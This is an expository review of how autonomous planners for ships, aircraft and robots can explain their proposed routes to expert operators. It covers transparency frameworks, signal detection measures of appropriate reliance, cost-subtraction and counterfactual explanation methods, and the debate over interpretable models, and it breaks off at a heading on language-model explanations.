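# Explaining autonomous systems' decisions to expert operators in safety-critical work

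## The operator's task and the terms used to study it

An autonomous collision avoidance system on a ship tracks the surrounding traffic, calculates a manoeuvre and displays it to a supervisor, who must accept or reject it before the ship reaches the turning point. The supervisor is an operator, a trained practitioner who oversees an autonomous system and can accept, change or reject its proposals. Air traffic controllers who review a computed clearance and mission staff who review a rover's traverse have a similar task. A planner is the software that searches the possible routes or actions and proposes one. A typical route planner scores each candidate with a cost function, usually a weighted sum of time, risk and other terms, and discards any that break a hard limit such as a maximum wave height. Research on explanations for operators studies what the display should contain so that operators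 accept sound proposals and catch faulty ones.

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the ship supervisor's basic task. The system alerts the supervisor when an encounter begins and proposes a trajectory, and the supervisor either approves it or takes control of the vessel. The supervisor may have been attending to something else a minute earlier. Porathe writes in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* that one remote operator will probably oversee several ships on long ocean transits, and will intervene so rarely that skills and "ship sense" fade. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) adds two more difficulties for operators, mode confusion (losing track of what the automation is controlling) and the pressure of a sudden takeover.

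### What the operator can check, and in how much time

The operator can check the planner's inputs, its goals, its limits and the outcome it predicts. The inputs are the ships it has detected, how it has classified them and whether its sensors are working. The goals are the terms of the cost function. The planner that Jose and colleagues used has seven, including collision risk, compliance with the traffic rules and deviation from the planned speed and course. The limits include a safe distance, which the international collision regulations (COLREGs) require without giving a standard figure. A developer therefore has to choose one, and an experienced officer may think it wrong for the waters at hand. The predicted outcome usually includes the closest point of approach, which is the smallest distance between two ships on their expected tracks. This prediction depends on an assumption about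 what the other ship will do, and Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, point out that nobody can generally know what a human at another ship's helm will do in a complex situation.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, present this material in layers, in the reverse order of the system's processing. The first layer shows the decision, with a planned track for the next three six-minute steps, a label showing that the ship will give way, and the size of the coming turn. The second adds the analysis, marking the ship that poses the highest risk and the directions in which own ship can manoeuvre. The last adds the input data, including every detected ship and the state of the sensors. They reason that supervisors want to know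 whether the system can avoid the collision before they want to know why it chose as it did.

How closely the operator can examine an explanation depends on the time available, for which Rødseth and colleagues define two terms. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest the operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the operation safe by itself. An operator can safely leave the controls only if T_DL > T_MR. Rødseth and colleagues suggest rough T_MR values of one minute for a crew member who is awake but busy with another task, and 20 minutes for one who is asleep. Reading an explanation is part of understanding the situation, so it counts towards T_MR. Two minutes of reading would triple a one-minute T_MR, unless the explanation saved time elsewhere.

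A developer debugging the same planner has no such deadline. The developer can replay the case, wants a complete record of the computation, and is looking for a fault that may affect thousands of other cases. A passenger has no decision to make and may want only reassurance from an explanation. Reassuring an operator about a bad manoeuvre is harmful. The operator needs the reasons for one proposal, in a form that exposes its weak points while there is still time to refuse it.

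### Transparency and explanation

Transparency means showing what the system perceives, intends and predicts, with or without reasons, while an explanation gives the reasons. Endsley (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, separates the two by time and purpose. Transparency concerns the present and future, and it supports situation awareness. Explainable AI mainly concerns the past, and it builds the operator's mental model, the general understanding of how the system works that the operator applies to each new case. On a ship's display, for example, showing the planned track is transparency, and a note that the original route would have passed too close to a ferry is an explanation.

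*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) concludes from this division that people under time pressure will decide mainly from the live display, and that explanations will mostly help them later, by improving their mental model. The report allows for explanation before the event when the operator has spare capacity, such as when a recommended course of action awaits a decision. Route approval fits that description. The planner has finished its calculation but the ship has not yet turned, so an explanation can still change what happens.

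Not all researchers separate transparency from explanation as Endsley does. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) includes an agent's reasoning process in transparency, along with its intent, performance and future plans. An experiment that "increases transparency" in this sense may therefore be adding explanations. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* (Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues, 2025) describes a literature with varied definitions and mixed results. The varied definitions probably account for some of the mixed results, so it is worth checking what the experimenters put on the screen when reading any finding about transparency.

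The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, developed by Chen and colleagues, is the most common way to specify that content. Endsley defined situation awareness in 1988 as having three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. The SAT model turns these levels into requirements for a display.

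- Level 1 covers intent: the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. For a ship, this might be "turning 12 degrees to starboard to give way".
- Level 2 covers the rationale: the reasoning behind the action and the constraints that the agent took into account, such as shallow water to port.
- Level 3 covers the projected outcome: predicted consequences, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in both, such as the expected passing distance and its margin of error.

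In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues do not require the levels of information in a display to build on each other in this way. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may decide well enough from the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the rationale. That is plausible when the projection is right, but if it rests on a bad input, an operator who skips the rationale (level 2) may lose the best chance of noticing the error.

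### How researchers measure the effects

Researchers measure situation awareness by asking participants about the situation. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, the experimenter freezes the simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks, for example, which ship will pass closest. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record. Blanking the screens prevents participants from looking up the answer, but the freeze interrupts the task. Endsley (2023) distinguishes awareness of the task from awareness of the agent. Questions about the traffic measure only the first, so a participant could answer them all correctly without knowing what the planner is about to do.

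Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. They can also give participants a second task and measure how much their performance on it drops, or record heart rate or pupil size. Early studies often use less exact substitutes. Jose and colleagues infer a higher workload from a question about whether explanations affected participants' ability to react quickly, which is at best related to workload.

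Trust is an attitude, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. They also use questionnaires to measure satisfaction, asking people how useful, clear or sufficient they found an explanation. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the operator does with the proposal. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) notes that reliance also depends on the stakes of the decision and the operator's own skill at the task, so it does not always match trust. More trust is not always the aim, either. Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since a clear view of an unreliable system should lower it.

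Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's correct proposals and rejecting its wrong ones. Its measure is a record of decisions set against the right answers, which Chen and colleagues sort with the vocabulary of signal detection theory:

| Proposal | Operator's response | Signal detection term | Type of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Hit | Proper use |
| Correct | Overrides it | Miss | Disuse |
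| Wrong | Accepts | False alarm | Misuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it with a right correction | Correct rejection | Proper disuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it with a wrong correction | None | Error |

The last row matters for route planning, where an operator may rightly distrust a route and then choose a worse one. An experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" cannot detect this.

A single accuracy figure hides most of what the table separates. In the experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each mission with the help of a recommender that was right 75% of the time. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been 75% accurate without catching a single error. Signal detection theory therefore computes sensitivity, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong:

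d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A person who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. The measure can mislead because d′ can rise even when operators accept more wrong proposals. Suppose that operators accept 90% of correct proposals and 60% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.03. With a new explanation they accept 97% and 75%, and d′ rises to about 1.21, but the correct rejection rate falls from 40% to 25%. Studies of safety-critical work therefore need to report the correct rejection rate separately.

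All these figures require a known right answer. In one encounter that Jose and colleagues showed to four marine officers, three declined the proposed manoeuvre because they wanted to talk to the other ships and take an alternative that broke a COLREG rule. The researchers were not scoring performance, so they did not judge whether the three were right to decline. Experimenters avoid this problem by using seeded errors, which are wrong proposals that they deliberately include in a trial.

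Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system computed. Researchers can measure it without involving an operator, either by comparing the stated reasons with the planner's recorded costs or by changing the factor the explanation cites and rerunning the planner to see whether the proposal changes. An explanation can be faithful even when the proposal is wrong.

A planner might propose a turn to starboard with the note "This turn passes the ferry at 900 metres; holding course would pass it at 200." Both numbers match what the planner computed, but it took the ferry's position from a report three minutes old, and the ferry has since altered course into the path of the turn. The supervisor finds the note short, relevant and phrased as a navigator would phrase it. She accepts the turn and later gives the note high ratings for satisfaction and trust, higher than she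 would have given a bare line on the chart. Yet the note makes her no more likely to catch the error, because it leaves out the age of the report.

The National Academies committee describes a mechanism that would produce such ratings. People base some of their trust on analogy, so a system that "talks like a pilot" gains credibility whatever its explanation contains. Experiments have also found a corresponding effect on behaviour, including one by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021 in which greater transparency lowered the correct rejection rate. These findings are a reason for caution about the ratings that Jose and colleagues collected. Their four officers rated the explanations useful but were less certain that the information was enough to accept or reject a manoeuvre, and the researchers warn that novelty may have inflated the favourable scores.

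### From rule traces to explainable planning

The first systems to explain themselves were the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned with hand-written rules. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, could answer questions about its advice by displaying the rules that had led to it. According to the National Academies committee, these traces improved trust and gave users some insight, but they failed as explanations because they reflected a narrow idea of what people want from an explanation. Some researchers have called the worst of them soliloquies, because they recited the entire course of reasoning to a listener who wanted one step of it or did not share the underlying model. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, draw a related lesson from linguistics, that a good explainer has to choose what to leave out, since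 explaining what the listener already knows suggests that there is more to understand. Deep learning then introduced neural networks, which have no readable rules to trace. The explainable AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, for which Mueller and colleagues wrote their review, concentrated on such systems. Explainable planning returns to software with explicit goals, costs and limits, from which a program can compute reasons directly. It often presents them as a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this option and not that one?"

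### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mueller and colleagues recommend evaluating the human and the machine together as one system. Few studies do this with real operators and realistic errors, and the rest of the evidence supports narrower claims. A formal derivation can prove that an explanation follows from the costs and limits the planner used to choose a route. Tests without users can show how often that holds across thousands of routes, how long the explanations become, and whether small changes in the weather forecast invalidate them. Neither method shows whether a navigator would understand the explanation.

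Interviews and workshops with practitioners are the best way to find out what a display omits, because practitioners know about things the planner does not model, such as a radio call to another ship. They are a poor way to judge whether an explanation works, because people cannot report errors they did not notice.

Controlled experiments can establish that a change in the explanation caused a change in decisions, but they do so with simplified tasks and inexperienced participants. In the vehicle-selection experiment, 131 undergraduates with an average age of 20 made 200 decisions each, with at most 25 seconds per decision. Jose and colleagues had four experienced officers who made four decisions each and could pause and rewind the video. Researchers can detect a difference of a few percentage points in correct rejections from the students' data, though it might not carry over to a ship's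 bridge. The officers' 16 decisions are too few to detect a difference that small. Simulator studies with trained operators fall between the two. For example, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) tested 34 navigators on situation awareness, workload and task performance.

Field experience is the only evidence of what happens after months of use, when the operator has seen the system be right several hundred times in a row. However, it rarely includes a comparison group, and serious errors are so uncommon that a long record without accidents may reflect a reliable system more than an attentive operator.

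## Deriving an explanation from a route planner's costs and limits

A planner that scores routes by adding up cost terms calculates how much each term contributes to every candidate's total. A program can subtract one candidate's terms from another's to find where the proposed route does better. Jose and colleagues explain ship manoeuvres this way. Subtraction works well when costs alone decided the choice. It gives no answer or a misleading one when a hard limit decided the choice, or when the operator asks about a route the planner never scored. Researchers have developed other methods for those cases.

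### Subtracting one route's costs from another's

Jose and colleagues start from a situation S, which consists of the ships and their predicted movements, and a set T of trajectories from which the planner can choose. The cost of a trajectory τ is a sum:

φ(S, τ) = f₁(S, τ) + f₂(S, τ) + … + fₙ(S, τ)

Each f measures one objective that a person would recognise, such as collision risk or departure from the planned course. The planner proposes τ*, the trajectory in T with the lowest total. The explanation compares τ* with an alternative τ′, the foil, in four steps:

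1. Choose a foil from T.
2. Find every term on which the proposal scores better than the foil, meaning every f for which f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′).
3. From these, take the term with the largest difference.
4. Express that term in a unit that navigators use, and insert it into a ready-made sentence.

Step 2 always finds at least one term if the proposal has a strictly lower total cost than the foil. The proposal's total minus the foil's is the sum of the differences between their terms. If that sum is negative, at least one of the differences must be negative too.

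The usefulness of the answer depends largely on the choice of foil. Jose and colleagues use two foils for each manoeuvre. The first is the track that the autopilot would follow if the planner did nothing, which answers the question "why turn at all?" For the second, they choose a type of manoeuvre, such as a turn to port, a reduction in speed or a track closer to the original route, and the program selects the lowest-cost candidate of that type. This makes the comparison fair, since almost any proposal would look good beside a badly executed port turn. A certified marine officer advised on the types, but the researchers selected one by hand for each scenario, so the method cannot yet work out which alternative a particular supervisor has in mind.

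Step 4 converts the costs because a navigator cannot judge a raw cost. The program replaces the collision-risk term with the closest point of approach, the traffic-rule term with the number of the COLREG rule, and the course and speed terms with the size of the change. The planner records these measures while it computes the costs, so they describe the same trajectories. They may still not explain the whole difference in cost between two trajectories. If a planner's collision term also depends on how fast two ships are closing, two trajectories with the same passing distance can have different costs, and the distance alone will not show why one is better.

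To give the supervisor time to read, the program simulates the encounter in advance in five-second steps, rerunning the planner at each step until it first departs from the autopilot's course, and then explains that manoeuvre. The planner also reruns every five seconds during the voyage, so if the other ship does something unexpected, the explanation may describe a manoeuvre that the planner no longer selects.

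### A worked example with three routes

The following example is invented. A planner scores ocean routes with the formula

cost = hours + w × probability of damage

where the weight w is 2,000. The weight is an exchange rate between safety and time. At this value, the planner will accept two extra hours at sea to lower the probability of damage by 0.001. It also has a hard limit, and discards any route with forecast waves above 4.0 metres.

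| Route | Hours | Probability of damage | Risk term (w × probability) | Cost | Wave limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.0005 | 1.0 | 11.0 | Within it |
| B | 8 | 0.002 | 4.0 | 12.0 | Within it |
| C | 9 | 0.0012 | 2.4 | 11.4 | Exceeds it (4.4 m) |

The planner proposes route A, and the operator asks why it did not choose B. Route A scores 3.0 better than B on risk and 2.0 worse on time, so it is better by 1.0 overall. Risk is the only term on which A scores better, and the four steps produce a sentence such as "Route A has a 5 in 10,000 chance of damage, and Route B has a 20 in 10,000 chance."

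The choice of route depends on the weight w. Routes A and B have equal cost when 10 + 0.0005w = 8 + 0.002w, which gives w ≈ 1,333. Below that value B has the lower cost, and above it A does. An operator who knows this can ask whether the shipping company values safety that highly on this voyage, which is a matter of policy and can't be determined from charts or forecasts.

Route C is different because the planner discarded it over the wave forecast. With a weight of 2,000, C costs 0.4 more than A, so the planner would have rejected it anyway. With a weight of 1,400, however, A costs 10.70, B costs 10.80 and C costs 10.68. C then has the lowest cost, so the wave limit is the only true reason for rejecting it.

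A program that applied the four steps to A and C at this weight would give a false reason for the choice. It would state that the planner chose A because A is less likely to damage the ship, since A's risk term is 0.70 and C's is 1.68. Those figures are correct, but the planner would have chosen C if the forecast wave height had been 3.9 metres. The operator needs to check how old the wave forecast is and how far off it might be, and this explanation directs her attention away from the forecast. A program can avoid this mistake by checking the hard limits before it compares costs. It can then report how far the foil exceeds the limit and whether the planner would have chosen the foil without that limit.

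### When risk is both a cost and a limit

Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, describe a vessel planner in which risk has both roles. The planner picks random points in the water and connects them into a tree of possible legs. At up to three points along each leg, it consults a Bayesian belief network, a model that combines evidence such as water depth, distance to shore and closest point of approach into probabilities. The network estimates how likely a collision or grounding is and how severe it would be, and the planner condenses these estimates into a risk index between 0 and 1. The cost of a leg is

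c = αℓ + (1 − α)βρ + γτ

where ℓ is the length of the leg, ρ is the risk index accumulated along it, τ is a penalty for turning, and α, β and γ are weights. The hard limit is separate from this formula. If the index exceeds 0.15 at any sampled point, the planner rejects the leg, whatever its average.

In an invented example, two legs of equal length are each sampled at three points. One has index values of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.02, and the other has 0.12 at all three. The first leg has less accumulated risk because its average is lower, 0.08 against 0.12, but the planner rejects it because of the single value of 0.20. An operator who saw only the cost terms would think the planner had rejected the safer leg. A correct explanation has to name where the risk peaks and which hazard causes it.

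The planner stores the data needed for such an explanation. When it cannot connect a point to the tree without breaking the limit, it leaves the point out of every route but keeps the network's estimates for it. A program can later use these to determine whether collision or grounding was the main hazard. The estimates apply to a ship arriving on a certain heading at a certain time, so the same patch of water may be dangerous at 14:10 and safe at 14:30.

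A risk index of 0.15 would mean little to a navigator because it is a score built from severity weights, 256 for a catastrophic outcome and 64 for a critical one, such as a hull breach. With a single hazard, 0.15 could stand for a 15% probability of catastrophe or a 60% probability of a critical outcome, and a captain would probably treat these very differently. Gezer and colleagues also set the network's weights themselves and did not calibrate it to accident data, so its probabilities can rank places but are not accident frequencies. "Risk index 0.20, limit 0.15" is therefore a faithful explanation that the operator cannot check, though she can check the predicted passing distance and the water depth that went into the index.

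Any explanation of this planner's routes would share the planner's other gaps. The planner does not consider the COLREGs, and may plan to pass another vessel on the forbidden side if the risk there is low. Because the COLREGs are not among its costs or limits, an explanation drawn from those could not mention them. The sampled points can also miss the true peak along a leg, and the planner then accepts a leg that breaks its own limit without recording the violation. Gezer and colleagues have so far run the planner only in a simulated entry to Kristiansund harbour in Norway, with other vessels that held their course and speed.

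### What the winning term leaves out

The sentence about routes A and B does not mention that A takes two hours longer, because the definition that Jose and colleagues use includes only the terms on which the proposal scores better. An operator with a berth booked in nine hours might reject A because of the extra time. The explanation could include it in a few words: "Route A lowers the chance of damage from 20 to 5 in 10,000 and takes two hours longer."

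With more terms, the largest gain alone may not explain the choice. Suppose that a proposal beats its foil by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 on three terms and loses by 1.0 on a fourth. It wins by 0.3 overall, but no two of the gains would outweigh the loss. A program can test for this by adding up the gains, largest first, until they exceed the total loss, and then naming every gain it added. Here it would name all three. The ranking also depends on how the developer divides the costs into terms. The ship planner has one term for departing from the planned course and another for changing from the previous one. Merging them could turn two minor reasons into the main one without altering any manoeuvre.

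The definition also assumes that the foil is one of the candidates in T, which guarantees that the proposal costs no more than the foil. The ship planner creates each candidate by holding one change of speed and one change of course, so if a supervisor would slow down now and turn later, that manoeuvre is not among the candidates. It might have a lower cost than the proposal under the same cost function. Step 2 could still find a term on which the proposal does better, and the program would then give a reason for a preference that the planner does not have. An interface has to be able to display the correct answer, which is that the planner never evaluated the manoeuvre.

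A faithful explanation can also rest on a wrong input, as the note about the ferry did. Suppose a storm moves faster than forecast, so the true probability of damage on route A is 0.0012 instead of the planner's estimate of 0.0005. Route A then costs 12.4, more than B at 12.0. The two routes break even when A's probability is 0.001, only double the estimate. Giving the operator this break-even probability would help her more than repeating the estimate, because she can consider whether forecasts in these waters are ever wrong by a factor of two.

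Prediction errors are easier to find when the explanation includes the prediction. *explainable navigation under uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a robot searching a building for a goal it cannot yet see. The explanation showed that the robot had overestimated the likelihood that a classroom led to the goal, and indicated how to correct the robot's predictive model. An explanation based only on distances would have made the detour look reasonable.

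In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Goldman and colleagues (2022) offer a more general way to trace a decision to its source. Their method applies to planners that use a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and the reward for getting there. They represent the planner's calculation as a graph of causes and effects, then search for the smallest sets of variables that account for the chosen action. The cause may be a feature of the current state, a reward, a transition probability or the value of a later state. For a ship that waits outside a harbour, the first three might be high waves at the entrance, a heavy penalty for grounding, and a high probability that the wind will drop within the hour. The operator would check each of these in a different place.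 The method is exact for problems with a fixed number of steps, and they offer approximations for larger ones.

### Replanning with the operator's restriction

An operator who questions a proposed route usually dislikes one feature of it, such as a leg that passes close to a sandbank, and rarely has a complete alternative in mind. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, describe a program that translates such an objection into a constraint, adds it to the planner's model, and runs the same planner again. The operator then compares the new plan with the original, and can add further constraints until she is satisfied with the explanation or prefers one of the new plans.

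In the running example, two robots move pallets between six shelves in a warehouse, and the best plan takes about 20 time units. A user asks why one of the robots, Jerry, drives from shelf 4 to shelf 5. The program forbids that move, so the planner has to deliver the pallets another way. The answer to the user's question is the extra time the new plan takes.

Krarup and colleagues collected 168 questions that 15 participants asked about plans shown in three videos, and 157 of them began with "why". The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included an action at all. Jose and colleagues answer this type of question by comparing a manoeuvre with the autopilot's track. Another 35 questions asked why the plan used one action and not another. Questions from 15 people watching videos are weak evidence of what a ship's officer would ask on watch, but their focus on particular actions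 agrees with a case that Krarup and colleagues cite from automated drilling. During development, users in that case mostly asked how the planner's model worked. Once they knew and trusted the model, they asked about particular actions and the alternatives to them.

In the example with three invented routes, if the operator asks why the ship cannot arrive within nine hours, the program adds a nine-hour limit. Routes B and C are fast enough, but C exceeds the wave limit, so the planner returns B at a cost of 12.0. The operator learns that arriving within nine hours would raise the cost by 1.0 because of the higher chance of damage.

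Adding a constraint can only remove options, so a planner that always finds the lowest-cost plan can never find a lower-cost one after a restriction. Any increase in cost shows the operator how much her preference adds. Many planners, however, do not always find the lowest-cost plan. The vessel planner of Gezer and colleagues, for example, returns a route that respects its limits but may not be the best one, because it can examine only a limited number of points before its deadline. If a restricted run of such a planner finds a lower-cost route, the operator was right to object and should normally take the new route. Subtracting cost terms cannot reveal that the planner missed a better route, because it compares only candidates the planner has already found.

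Restrictions help less with route C. If the operator asks for C specifically, the planner returns no plan. She cannot tell whether a limit forbids the route or the planner has failed to find it, which Krarup and colleagues note can happen with complex problems. A restriction only adds conditions, so she cannot use one to lift the wave limit and see what would happen without it. The operator and the planner also need a shared vocabulary. She can forbid a leg or set an arrival time because the planner's model contains legs and times, but she cannot ask for a route on which the crew will sleep better unless someone has modelled sleep.

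### The smallest change that would make the foil the best route

Inverse planning holds the operator's preferred route fixed and changes the map. In *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021) take a path the user expected and compute the fewest map changes that would make it the lowest-cost path. Their maps consist of polygons, each with a terrain type that has its own cost per metre. The resulting explanation is a list of polygons whose terrain would have to be different.

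The method was tested on a map of a university campus in Barcelona with an imagined robot. The planner weighted each metre as 1 unit on flat ground and 8 on stairs or close to walls. It sent the robot a long way round, and the user asked why it had not taken a shorter path over the stairs. The program's explanation was that the shorter path would be chosen if two staircases were as easy as flat ground. A person can picture that condition more easily than a difference between two sums. The explanations in the paper's five examples required changes to between 2 and 37 polygons, and the longest included areas that would have to become harder to cross for the planner to choose the user's long path.

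Checking the foil against every other possible path would take far too long, so they also devised a method that builds up the comparison gradually:

1. Find the cheapest path on the current map and add it to a list of rivals.
2. Compute the fewest changes to the original map that make the foil at least as cheap as every rival on the list.
3. Apply the changes and find the cheapest path again.
4. Stop if it is the foil. Otherwise, add the new path to the list and return to step 2.

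Vos and Lutz (2026), in *Counterfactual Routing Using Integer Programming with Constraint Generation*, use a similar procedure and include hard limits. They entered it in a 2025 competition on routes for wheelchair users in Amsterdam. In the competition's model, a user will not take a path that is too narrow or has too high a kerb, so the planner treats its cost as infinite. The program may change the width, kerb height or type of a path, and it minimises the number of changes. For instance, it could tell a user that her route would have been the best if a certain road were not a bicycle path. Making a path usable may take two changes if it is too narrow and its kerb is too high.

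Counting changes distinguishes the two cases of route C that look the same under subtraction, so it shows the operator whether the limit was the only obstacle. With a weight of 2,000, two things must change before the planner can choose C. The waves must drop to 4.0 metres, and C's probability of damage must fall from 0.0012 to below 0.001. With a weight of 1,400, only the waves must drop.

Several answers can be equally small. With a weight of 2,000, route B would win if its own probability of damage fell below 0.0015, or if A's rose above 0.001. Each is a single change, but they concern the weather on different routes. Brandão and colleagues point out that their program can list all the smallest answers by solving the problem again with the earlier ones excluded. Sometimes there is no answer. If the user's path is a long detour and the terrain types have nearly the same cost, it will not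 be the lowest-cost path even with the easiest terrain along its whole length. This is also useful to know, because it means that no correction to the terrain map would justify the path.

The smallest change is not necessarily the most plausible one. Brandão and colleagues count every change of terrain equally for simplicity, although they note that the method can be extended. An operator would find it realistic for a forecast to drop from 4.4 to 4.0 metres, but not for a sandbank to become ten metres deeper. A version for ship routing should probably favour changes to the inputs that are most often wrong, such as forecasts and traffic reports. *Why Did My Robot Choose This Path?* gives somewhat richer reasons. It applies inverse optimisation to off-road vehicles and includes terrain, environmental factors and the robot's own capabilities in the explanations.

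Computing time matters if the operator is waiting. On the competition's final test problems, Vos and Lutz's program averaged 9.0 seconds and the next-fastest entry 118.8. The slower time is about twice the one-minute response time of a busy crew member, without counting the time needed to read the explanation. Vos and Lutz's program came fourth for the quality of its answers, probably in part because the competition accepted changes that made a route very close to the user's the best one, while Vos and Lutz required an exact match, which can take more changes. They also expect much longer computing times when the user's route scores far worse than the best one. An operator may most need an explanation in those cases, because her view of the situation differs most from the planner's model of it.

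### Planners that search as controllers do

All these methods explain a planner designed without explanation in mind. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) instead designs the search around how air traffic controllers reason. It starts from a type of display that marks the headings or positions open to an aircraft as safe or unsafe and leaves the choice to the controller. The control centre in Maastricht introduced such a display in 2024. These displays are kept simple, and those for rerouting typically allow only one extra waypoint, which may be inefficient when several other aircraft are in the way.

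The planner applies the same idea repeatedly. From the aircraft's current position, it works out every point that the aircraft could fly to next without breaking a constraint. There are five constraints:

- a separation of at least five nautical miles from other aircraft
- a maximum delay
- a maximum turning angle
- a minimum distance between waypoints
- a maximum number of extra waypoints, if the controller wants one

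The points that remain are the solution space. The planner chooses among them with A*, a standard search method that adds the flying time so far to an estimate of the time remaining and continues from the point with the lowest sum. The planner then computes a new solution space from that point and repeats the process until it reaches the sector exit.

This design makes hard limits easy to explain. When a controller asks why the route does not pass through a certain point, the program can test the point against the limits and report which one it breaks, in terms the controller already uses. The fastest version of the search averaged 3.69 milliseconds per path in a Dutch airspace sector, on a grid with five-mile spacing, so a controller could also try out alternatives by dragging a waypoint across the screen and seeing the consequences immediately.

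Zou and colleagues did not test whether controllers find the planner easier to understand. They rely on earlier studies of the displays, in which controllers made the decisions themselves. Following a search over several waypoints is harder than reading one map of safe positions, so the benefit may not fully carry over. The planner's simplifying assumptions also limit the questions it can be used to answer. It keeps each aircraft at a constant speed and on one level. When it plans a route for a new arrival, it treats the aircraft already in the sector as moving obstacles with known, fixed paths. If a controller asks why the planner did not turn one of those aircraft, or move the new arrival to a different level, the foil is outside the search space.

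## Testing explanations without operators

A developer can check many qualities of an explanation before any navigator sees it, using only the planner's records, a list of questions and a clock. Five properties matter most:

- Faithfulness to what the planner computed.
- Consistency, meaning that different wordings of a question get the same answer.
- Completeness, meaning that the explanation includes everything that bore on the choice, such as the two extra hours on route A.
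- Length, counted in words, figures or map layers.
- Delay, the time from the question to the answer.

A developer has to test these together, because an explanation can do well on one by failing another. For example, an explanation can most easily avoid false claims by claiming almost nothing.

Faithfulness is fairly easy to achieve when a program takes the reasons directly from the planner's own costs and limits, but much harder to guarantee when a separate model writes the explanation after the planner has decided. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text that is probable given its training and the material supplied with the question. If that material doesn't contain the reason for a choice, the model can still produce a plausible one, and the wording won't show that it is false. A false reason may do more harm than no reason. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible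 Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) cites research by Koehler in which merely presenting an explanation for a claim made people think the claim more likely to be true.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should not rely on explanations of black-box models when mistakes can do serious harm. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owners keep secret. Developers usually explain one by building a second, simpler model that reproduces most of its outputs. The second model must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. If it matches the original 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user cannot tell which.

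Even a model that reproduces every output of a system may do so for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. The same could happen with a route planner that avoids shallow water. A model that imitates it might use distance from the shore instead of depth, which would match the planner's routes on most coasts but not in a steep fjord, where the water is deep right up to the rocks.

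Rudin recommends interpretable models, whose form is restricted so that people can follow the calculation. She disputes the common belief that this restriction makes them less accurate. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%, and interpreting the results helped the team find and correct errors in the data. She also reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors.

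Her evidence comes mostly from models that score one case at a time. Many planners use a readable model, with actions, costs and limits that people wrote down, yet their users still need explanations. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) attribute this partly to the amount of computation involved. For example, there are 720 ways to choose three of ten sites and the order in which to visit them, too many to compare by hand even for someone who understands every rule. Comparing the plan with a single foil makes part of the search small enough to check.

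Users also need explanations because their understanding of the problem may differ from the planner's. Chakraborti and colleagues describe model reconciliation, a method that searches for the smallest set of corrections to the user's understanding that would make the proposed plan the best one according to it. Suppose a supervisor believes there are 12 metres of water over a bank, while the planner's chart shows 6. The explanation would be that one difference. If the planner's chart is out of date, the same explanation shows her the error. However, the original version of the method assumes that the program already has a correct model of what the user believes. Several sets of corrections can also tie for smallest, and people do not find them equally valuable.

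Weld and Bansal point out that even when a search algorithm provably finds the lowest-cost plan, the proof depends on descriptions of actions that are usually approximations. They accept that a simplified explanation will differ from the real computation, and recommend letting users ask further questions until they are satisfied. This works only if the further answers are faithful too.

Rudin's objection has little force against an explanation that subtracts the planner's costs or reruns the planner with a restriction, because the figures come from the planner. It applies much more strongly when another model selects what to report about those figures.

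### A language model that explains a lunar rover's route

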